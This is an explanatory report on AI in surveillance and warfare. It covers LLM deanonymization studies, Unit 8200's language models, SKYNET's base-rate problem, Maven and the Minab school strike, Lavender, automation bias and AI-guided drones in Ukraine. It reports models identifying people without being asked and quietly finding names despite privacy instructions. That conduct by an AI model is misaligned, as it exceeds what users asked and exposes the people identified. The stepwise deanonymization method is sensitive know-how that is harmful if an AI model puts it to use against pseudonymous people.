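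By 2026 researchers had moved from guessing a writer's city to naming the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and handles, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. It correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess in the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

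Lermen and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, looking for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model extracts telling details from each person's posts.
2. Another model converts the details into a list of numbers, and a search finds the 100 accounts with the most similar lists.
3. Stronger language models pick the likeliest account and check it against the LinkedIn profile.
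4. The model gives a confidence score, and the researchers discard matches below a threshold.

The method found 45% of the people when the threshold was set so that 99% of the remaining matches were correct. The first two steps alone found about 4%, and an older statistical technique found 0.1%, so most of the gain came from the model comparing candidates the way an investigator would.

These figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. People who link to LinkedIn from their profiles do not much mind being found, and Lermen and colleagues accept that they are easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. People who write more are also easier to identify. In a separate test on Reddit users who discussed films, the method identified 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

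Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people and asked fifteen model set-ups to name the person behind each one. The best five named the right person in 47–48% of interviews, and two of those five used open-weight models. Six set-ups were right 89–97% of the time when the model claimed high confidence. An investigator using one of these six could therefore ignore the less confident answers and expect most of the rest to be correct.

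However, Wen and Li's subjects had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question sessions, and there were web pages about them. When the two researchers tried 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Ordinary chatbot users also seem fairly hard to identify. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) compared anonymous prompts with other conversations by known users, and could identify at most about 10% of users in a large general collection, even when it tolerated wrongly accepting one outsider in ten.

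*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can identify people by combining clues that identify nobody individually. The researchers gave GPT-5 two of a person's film ratings, with the dates and often the scores slightly altered, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix records. It succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for an algorithm designed for the task. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, so the result depends considerably on the model. In another test, a Gemini agent with web access studied 40 search histories from AOL's 2006 release, and the researchers could confirm ten of the names it produced. They had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so this success rate can't be generalized to the public. An intelligence agency has an advantage over these researchers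 because it can add its own records to what is on the web.

Ko and colleagues also found that a model may identify someone without being asked. In one set of 20 cases, Claude 4.5 named the right person 16 times while doing what looked like a routine analysis. An agency that forbids its staff to unmask people would therefore also have to check whether its software does so. Telling the model to respect privacy only partly solves the problem. Wen and Li found that such an instruction greatly reduced the number of names in the answers, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the name during its search.

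### Unit 8200's model and Microsoft's response

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, uses small language models to transcribe Palestinians' calls, translate them into Hebrew and classify them. +972 Magazine, which investigated with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reports that West Bank commanders can now read intercepts without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's linguists. Two sources said that the army uses the models to find people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Intelligence sources said that arrests had become significantly more frequent, and one described "a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

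The unit has also been building a much larger model. OpenAI turned down the unit's request for direct access to its models, although the army later bought them through Microsoft. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the unit was training its own model on intercepted conversations, and an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader had already described it in a public lecture. This is good evidence that the model exists, but the figure of 100 billion words of Arabic for its training data comes from a single source. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has deployed it.

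The model is trained on ordinary conversation because spoken Arabic is scarce online. A call asking someone to meet a friend by the school has no intelligence value but is excellent training data. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking personal information from people it did not suspect of anything to train a tool that could later help identify suspects. The army would not answer specific questions but said that professionals follow a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

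Microsoft's best-known response concerned the storage of calls rather than this model. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms. In August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, using a system that began operating in 2022. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped the army prepare deadly airstrikes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*.

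Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had cut off certain cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that Microsoft's review had established that its products were used for mass surveillance. Smith was more cautious in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, writing that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

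Microsoft could switch the services off, which Anthropic cannot do with Claude Gov, but it knew little about what its customer was doing. Its investigators examined the company's own accounts, documents and emails, but did not open the ministry's files because of Microsoft's privacy commitments. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. Switching the services off may also have had a limited effect, since Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Microsoft has since promised better checks before signing national-security contracts and given employees an anonymous way to report misuse.

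### SKYNET and the problem of rare targets

Better data does not entirely solve the problem of using software to find a few dangerous people in a whole population. One example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers by studying how phones moved around Pakistan. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the agency's slides about the program, *SKYNET*, from June 2012. According to the slides, the NSA scanned about 55 million "selectors", which are identifiers such as phone numbers. Some people have several phones, so the number of people scanned is not the same as the number of selectors.

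The NSA had seven known courier phones. It trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on six of them and tested whether the model could pick out the seventh, repeating this for each phone in turn. It used 100,000 random Pakistani phones for comparison. When the analysts accepted missing half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones.

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% sounds excellent, but what an analyst needs to know is how many of the flags are right. If N is the number of phones, T the number of real targets, m the share of targets the program misses and f the false-alarm rate, then:

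share of flags that are right = T(1 − m) / [T(1 − m) + (N − T)f]

The slides do not give the number of real targets, so this example assumes 2,000. The program would catch 1,000 of them and wrongly flag about 99,000 of the other 54,998,000 phones, or 0.18%. The table shows how the result changes as the false-alarm rate falls.

| False-alarm rate | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
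|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18%, first version | 1,000 | about 99,000 | about 1% |
| 0.018%, a tenfold cut | 1,000 | about 9,900 | about 9% |
| 0.008%, the NSA's improved version | 1,000 | about 4,400 | about 19% |

About four out of five of the improved version's flags would still be wrong. If there were only 200 real targets, about 2% of its flags would be right. The 0.008% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it corresponds to only eight phones out of 100,000. The share of couriers missed is based on very few known cases. The NSA improved the program by training it on extra phones from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, but it used only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so the program may have partly learned the analysts' idea of how a courier travels. The slides label an Al Jazeera reporter as a member of a terrorist group on the basis of his travel, and a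 journalist covering militants might well travel like a courier.

The program was still much better than chance. The NSA was already monitoring six of the 100 phones it ranked highest, compared with an expected 0.13 or so in a random 100. An agency can examine only the top 100 instead of acting on every flag. Some commentators concluded that SKYNET was killing thousands of innocent people. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* described this as unlikely, although experts consulted for the article criticised the small training set. Another leaked presentation, in ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), lists triage by analysts as the last step. It isn't publicly known how carefully they did this or what happened to the people they selected.

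The same arithmetic limits the newer methods. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their attack could still find 9% of the matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. That would require wrongly matching no more than about one account in a million, but they tested the attack on only 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

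### Warning of attacks and civil liberties

The best argument for these systems is speed. If two people discuss a bombing on Monday and carry it out on Wednesday, a linguist who reaches the recording on Friday is too late to help prevent it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at Oxford, told +972 that a tool like ChatGPT could help analysts "detect threats humans might miss", though it could also lead them to false connections. Supporters can also argue that the software may expose fewer private conversations to people than linguists would, because it discards most calls before anyone reads them.

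A low share of correct flags does not by itself defeat this argument. If an analyst can check each flag by looking at records for ten minutes, 99 false alarms may be acceptable to find one real courier. They are harder to justify if a flag leads to an arrest. Several of +972's sources said that in the West Bank a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lets the army hold someone without charge for six months and then extend the term. Whether a program is defensible can therefore depend on whether the agency investigates its flags before acting on them.

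More accurate models would address only some of the civil-liberties objections. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 that the most pressing issue in the West Bank was how many arrests the models made possible, rather than how often they were wrong. One said he could use the same data to follow human-rights activists or monitor Palestinian construction. A perfectly accurate system would make such monitoring easier. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use cheap identification to unmask dissidents and journalists.

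### Does combining lawful data amount to mass surveillance?

An agency may not need to intercept communications, because it can buy location records, scrape public posts and consult public registers. Defenders of this practice argue that software that combines these records faster creates no new intrusion, because each record is lawful to obtain, advertisers and journalists can get many of them too, and detectives have always combined information from different sources.

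The opposing argument is that combining records reveals facts that no single record contains. A location record without a name shows a phone at one address at night and at an office during the day. A property register and a staff page may be enough to supply the name, which then links a known person to the phone's visits to a clinic or a union meeting. Ko and colleagues saw this with the AOL search histories, where no single clue identified the user, but once the user was identified, years of searches about illness, debt and family trouble were tied to a name. This work now costs a few dollars per person, so cost no longer prevents it.

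In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a suspect's phone-location records, partly because a long record reveals so much about a person's life. That supports the idea that collecting enough individually harmless data can amount to a search. But the police in that case had demanded the records from phone companies rather than buying them, and the Court said it was not considering collection for national security. European data-protection law covers information about anyone who is "identifiable", so it should apply to more supposedly anonymous data as re-identification improves, but it also leaves national security to governments.

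An "any lawful use" contract leaves the limits on surveillance to the law. A contractual ban on mass surveillance would add to those limits only if the parties agree on what the term means. The most workable test is probably how many people the software examines without any prior reason to suspect them, rather than how the agency obtained each record. SKYNET would count as mass surveillance under this test because it scored 55 million phones to find a few couriers, while looking up one suspect in the same database would not. The test would also cover checking every airline passenger against a watch list, which many people accept, so a usable ban would also have to consider how much the software reveals about each person and what officials may do with the result.

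## AI in choosing targets

An intelligence agency can tolerate many false alarms if its analysts investigate each one before anybody makes an arrest. Targeting staff also check what their software proposes, but they often have less time, and nobody can undo a strike.

### From data feeds to a proposed target

Project Maven's object detectors now form one part of a larger product, the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir makes. It is a decision-support system, so a commander still has to approve each strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. A target passes through it roughly like this:

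1. Satellite images, radar tracks, intelligence reports and existing target records come together in one program.
2. Detection software marks objects in the images, and the system links them to whatever the records hold about the same place.
3. The system suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them.
4. For each target, it compares ways to strike, including the fuel and munitions each would need.
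5. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and operations officers review the proposal, and a commander approves or rejects it.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff do much of this by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

A proposed target can be wrong because a detector has mistaken one object for another, such as a farm lorry for a missile launcher. This mostly happens with moving targets. A proposed target can also be wrong because it came from an old list and the place has changed since, which is mostly a problem with buildings.

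Public figures on the first kind of error are scarce and old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The detectors may have improved since then. A detector that is right 60% of the time can still help an analyst decide where to look, but its output would be a poor reason to fire at something the analyst had not examined.

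Besides making the legal judgements about civilians, reviewers have to confirm that the proposed target has been correctly identified. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. If they check only the database entry that produced the proposal, they can confirm only that the software copied it correctly.

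Language models seem to have a supporting role. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. However, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The Times' account is probably better evidence, because it draws on officials while The Decoder was repeating earlier reports. The two accounts may also describe the same work, since people could reasonably disagree about whether Claude suggested a target if, for example, it found a report that mentions a radar station and Maven turned the location into a proposal.

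### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the school day. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound. It says the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room after the first strike, and the second hit that room directly.

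Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead. Some later accounts give 168 as the total, while others give it as the number of children and add 14 adults. Airwars' count is the most reliable because it identifies victims by name.

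The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found from satellite images that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and later had its own entrances, brightly painted walls and a sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless gave Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters running the war, a code that labelled the building as a military target. Early accounts were less clear, with one source telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the target list described the building as a factory and another mentioning an arms depot nearby.

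At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Decoder says that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule. So for about seven years the Pentagon had information that could have saved the school, but the people choosing targets did not see it.

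Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also displayed more general alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets needed re-verifying, but that commanders set them aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites until last. That order makes sense for a launcher that may move overnight, but it left some of the oldest records unchecked. If CNN's sources are right, the Minab strike can't be explained only by people not knowing that the data was old.

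The Los Angeles Times reports that Hegseth had also cut a number of civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from ten members to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve the team. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Current and former officials said in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) that the programme Hegseth ended would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. It is less certain that the programme would have saved this school. A former official told the Associated Press that the Pentagon's no-strike list, which covers places such as schools and hospitals, was known to be out of date before the cuts stopped work on updating it.

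American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for such a large assault left less time to finalise them. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

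After the strike, Palantir added a check to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the check had already caught some anomalies. Its addition suggests that Palantir could have built it before the war if somebody had asked, but does not prove that the old product was defective, since Maven may have done everything the Pentagon had ordered.

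In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. Albergotti's sources went further, arguing that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Those accounts came early, whereas the claim of over-reliance came in September from people directly involved in the inquiry. The explanations are fairly compatible, since people made the wrong record and misplaced confidence in Maven was one reason that others did not question it.

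In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times notes that the mission's report isn't binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on it. A version of the Pentagon's own report had been with Centcom since April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. In 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

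The delay can also affect later strikes. Cohen's sources said that Centcom shared investigators' interview findings with only a handful of officers, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. They also said that the Pentagon had not ordered the usual in-depth assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An American official responded that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that assessment.

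### How long a reviewer has

A rough calculation shows why the pace matters. If a headquarters approves D targets a day and has R review teams working in parallel around the clock:

time per target = R × 86,400 seconds / D

At 1,000 targets a day, a new target comes up every 86 seconds. If 20 teams share the checking, each target gets about 29 minutes. That is probably enough time to compare two satellite images and search a public map, but not to order a new image or wait for another agency to reply. If 2% of the records are out of date, 20 wrong targets enter the process on the first day.

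Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose three reviewers check 20 wrong targets in turn, and each catches half of the stale records that reach them. If their chances of noticing are independent, 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 wrong targets get through on average. If all three rely on the same database entry for each target, nearly all 20 may get through. Minab looks more like the second case. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, confidence that the site was military remained high at every stage of review.

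The 20 teams and the 2% are assumptions, and real planners do not have to do everything in one day. If the same teams had spread the work over five days, they would have had 2.4 hours for each target. Albergotti writes that Centcom probably had the compound on a list compiled over decades, so it could have checked many fixed sites in advance, but not a launcher that appeared during the war.

Software can also lead reviewers to spend less time on each target. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

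### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army has used two systems in Gaza that have drawn similar criticism. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender reportedly marks people. The army has spoken openly about the Gospel. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

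Lavender is much more contested. +972 Magazine and Local Call published the main investigation in April 2024, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The army replied in a statement that the Guardian published.

| Question | What the officers told +972 | What the army replied |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that scored most people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and marked up to 37,000 | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack |
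| How did officers check a name? | Often for about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| How often was it wrong? | About 10% of the time, judging by a sample of several hundred names | No figure |
| How many civilian deaths were acceptable? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, during the early weeks | Officers assess each strike separately and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

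The army also said that it does not use AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an officer from Unit 8200 described software that learned from known militants and ranked other people by how closely they resembled those militants. The rest of the disagreement is harder to settle because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they say happened, so both could be telling the truth. Six officers agreeing on the main points is substantial evidence, but they were anonymous and may not have seen how every unit worked.

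If the officers' numbers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked in error. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have gone through the list in about 206 hours. Confirming that the target was a man would not reveal that the system had confused him with somebody else. The 10% figure is the share of flags that were wrong, so unlike SKYNET's false-alarm rate, it needs no adjustment for the number of people scanned. But it depends on the judgment of the officers who checked the sample and on whom they counted as a militant.

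### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. It includes acting on wrong suggestions and missing problems because the machine did not flag them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both in students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% of responses followed it, although other instruments showed the error.

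The Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag stale records seem to have made the first of these mistakes. Maven gave no warning about the school, and they apparently took that as a sign that the record was sound. The experiment tested students in a laboratory rather than targeting officers, and no lives were at stake, but it shows that an aid can make people worse at a task they could do without it.

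A later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), found that two-person crews made errors from automation bias about as often as individuals, which suggests that adding a second person may not protect an army from them. Training people about the bias reduced the number who followed wrong instructions, but not the number who missed what the aid had missed. Other work by the same researchers found that people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. This is a practical reason to publish investigations, apart from the duty to the families.

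In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to trained officers, but a short course on new software might teach an officer just enough to trust it too much.

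### Whether these systems can reduce civilian harm

Supporters argue that people were bombing the wrong buildings long before they had AI. In 1999 the CIA, using old maps, gave the American military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. A program could check every site on a target list against recent images, business registers and public maps, which no staff could do by hand for thousands of places. It could also suggest a smaller munition or an hour when a building is empty. Albergotti compares the debate with the one over self-driving cars, where a single accident can turn people against the technology even if it has fewer accidents than human drivers.

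The argument is plausible, and Minab supports it in one respect, since a simple automatic comparison might have caught the mistake. But the benefit depends on what an army does with the time it saves. If staff approve the same number of targets and use the spare time to check them, civilians should be safer. If the army hits more targets instead, as the United States did in its Iran campaign, civilians may be worse off even if the error rate falls. An army that hits 100 targets with a 2% error rate makes two mistakes, while one that hits 1,000 with a 1% error rate makes ten.

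Researchers can compare the crashes per mile of self-driving cars and human drivers, but armies publish almost no comparable data on strikes. The American military told reporters that it has "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without that record, nobody can compare civilian deaths in strikes that used AI with deaths in similar strikes that did not. The comparison would also have to account for the kind of target and the pace of the campaign, and use death counts made by people outside the command that ordered the strikes.

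An army could test part of the claim before the next war. It could add records it knows are out of date, such as a school still listed as a barracks, to a practice target list and give the list to two groups of reviewers, one with the software and one without. It could then count how many bad records each group caught in the same amount of time, and how many good targets each wrongly rejected. Palantir's new check would be an obvious candidate for this test. It has reportedly caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but means little without a count of the ones it missed.

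## Autonomous drones and their countermeasures

The pilot of a small attack drone often has only seconds to deal with a target, compared with the minutes that staff reviewing targets at a headquarters may have, and may lose contact with the drone before it arrives. Engineers have therefore built drones that do part of the pilot's job themselves. In Ukraine, both armies have automated their drones gradually, usually in response to something the other side had just done.

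### Why jamming leads to on-board guidance

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, a type that hobbyists first built for racing. A camera on the drone sends live video to the pilot, who steers by radio. The pilot ordinarily needs two radio links, one for the video and one for the controls, all the way to the target.

A jammer drowns out these links with noise on the same frequencies. It works best at the end of the flight, because radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance. For the control link:

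jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

When a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 500 m from a jammer on its target, the jammer's signal at the drone is 400 times stronger than the pilot's if both transmitters have equal power. The drone is also flying low by this point, so hills and buildings may block the pilot's signal.

On-board guidance removes the need for a link in this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects an object on the screen. Using a technique called machine vision, a small computer on the drone stores what the object looks like, finds it again in each new video frame and corrects the course. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose software takes over for the last 500 m. The pilot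 selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

Jammers also disrupt satellite navigation. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukraine has drones that work out their position by comparing camera images of roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures.

### Measure and countermeasure in Ukraine

Piloted drones spread along the front after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and jammers spread in response. Armies had once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but soldiers began putting them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most first-person-view (FPV) drone units hit their targets only 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official mainly blamed jamming.

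*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies had been working on machine vision since at least mid-2023. Russia put it on its Lancet-3 attack drone later that year, but the lock-on often failed. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Ukraine showed its own machine-vision drones in March 2024, but that summer a Ukrainian manufacturer said the guidance algorithms were still too weak.

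Russia had meanwhile developed a simpler answer to jamming, the fibre-optic drone. It unwinds a thin glass cable that carries the video and commands, so a jammer has no radio link to attack. Armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag, but from mid-2024 Russian forces used these drones for precise strikes on armoured vehicles. A year later, Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian production.

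On-board guidance for cheap Ukrainian drones started to work in autumn 2024. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) summarises a study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Ukrainian developers mostly retrained free open-source models on combat footage, often from one sector of the front and one type of drone. The government keeps the footage on its own computers and releases only the finished software, encrypted so that Russia can't easily copy it from a captured drone. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, Bondar could confirm AI guidance on only about 10,000, though she thought the real number might be much higher.

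She estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. That June, Stepanenko found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. By November, however, jamming had forced Ukrainian pilots to rely on AI guidance, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). One pilot described a strike 20 km away on what looked like a Russian tank, and said "we simply could not hit it" without the guidance.

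Russia also kept working on machine vision. In May 2025 its developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. By July 2026 Russia was also flying an AI version of its Molniya drone. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that the Ukrainians shot one down instead of jamming it. The Ukrainian specialist Beskrestnov warned that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya, so each side now uses both machine vision and fibre-optic control to get past jammers.

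Jamming doesn't stop a drone that has no radio link, so defenders have to destroy it. Missiles are too expensive to use against hundreds of drones a night, so Ukraine built interceptor drones, which fly into other drones or explode beside them. Their main target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that Russia launches in large numbers. UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, reports that interceptors cost $3,000–5,000 each and that air-defence units were using them at scale by the end of 2025. They account for about 30% of Ukraine's air-defence kills. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put their average success rate at 68%. At that rate, Ukraine would use about 1.5 interceptors, costing $4,400–7,400, for each drone it destroys, while a Shahed can cost $100,000 or more. This estimate leaves out the cost of radars and crews, as well as any launches that Zelenskyy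 didn't count as attempts.

Russia next made its drones faster. An ordinary Shahed reaches about 185 km/h, according to C-UAS Hub, a trade site. The newer, jet-powered Geran-4 usually cruises at 300–350 km/h, and a Ukrainian air-force officer says that Russia is fitting it with machine vision (VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran*). According to Ukrainian figures, Russia's launches of jet-powered drones rose from a few hundred in June 2026 to nearly 3,000 in August. In late September, one hit a locomotive in the Odesa region. It isn't clear how much worse Ukraine's interceptors do against these faster drones.

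| Measure | First effective use | What the other side did | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-piloted drones | From 2022, by both armies | Jammed them; hit rates had fallen by July 2024 | Up to two years, shrinking gradually |
| Fibre-optic control | Mid-2024, by Russia | Copied it, but still lagged in production in June 2025 | At least a year |
| On-board guidance on cheap drones | Autumn 2024, by Ukraine | Announced serial production of the Tyuvik in May 2025 | About eight months |
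| Interceptor drones | At scale by the end of 2025, by Ukraine | Launched nearly 3,000 jet-powered drones in August 2026 | About eight months |

Each period runs until the enemy copied the method or fielded a countermeasure. The periods are rough, since announcing serial production does not mean the drones have reached the front, and none of the four methods has stopped working altogether.

The drone war in Ukraine is the clearest battlefield case of constant reaction, because each change responded to a problem the enemy had already caused. Responses were slow when they required new technology. Ukraine was seeking machine vision by 2023 to get around jamming, but had little that worked on cheap drones until late 2024, and its pilots kept missing in the meantime. Russia's machine vision also failed, but Russia had developed fibre-optic drones in parallel and could use those instead.

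### How far to trust the hit rates

Bondar says that on-board guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so Ukrainian units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her figures are roughly consistent, since dividing 1 by the hit rate gives an average of 5 to 10 drones per hit without guidance and fewer than 1.5 with it.

The baseline hit rate, without guidance, is less certain. If ordinary units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, as the Ukrainian official said in 2024, guidance improved their hit rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, well below the three- or fourfold gain Bondar reports. The two baselines may reflect different pilots or levels of jamming.

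Hit rates also depend on which flights are counted. A manufacturer told Ukrainian media in May 2025 that machine vision worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones, partly because pilots struggled to get quadcopters close enough to lock on. If only half the drones get close enough and 80% of those hit, the overall hit rate is 40%. The same manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. The Fourth Law's drone now takes over from the pilot at about that distance, which suggests progress, but a company's test on one old car is much easier than finding a camouflaged vehicle under fire.

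Breaking Defense suggested that Ukraine's plans could bring a twelvefold increase in killing power. But if half of a fixed number of drones hit four times as often and the rest hit as often as before, total hits rise only 2.5 times.

### The last seconds and the choice of target

A drone that steers itself at a vehicle its pilot has chosen is not an autonomous weapon, since a person selected the target. According to Bondar, it steers itself for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 40 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 metres a second. Even so, if a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the drone has locked on, a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack. The software may also switch to the wrong object, as the Lancet's did.

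In a swarm, several drones coordinate with one another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reports that by 2025 Ukrainian units were using swarms in which an operator chooses the target and the drones work out among themselves how to strike it. The operator still makes the targeting decision but controls less of the attack.
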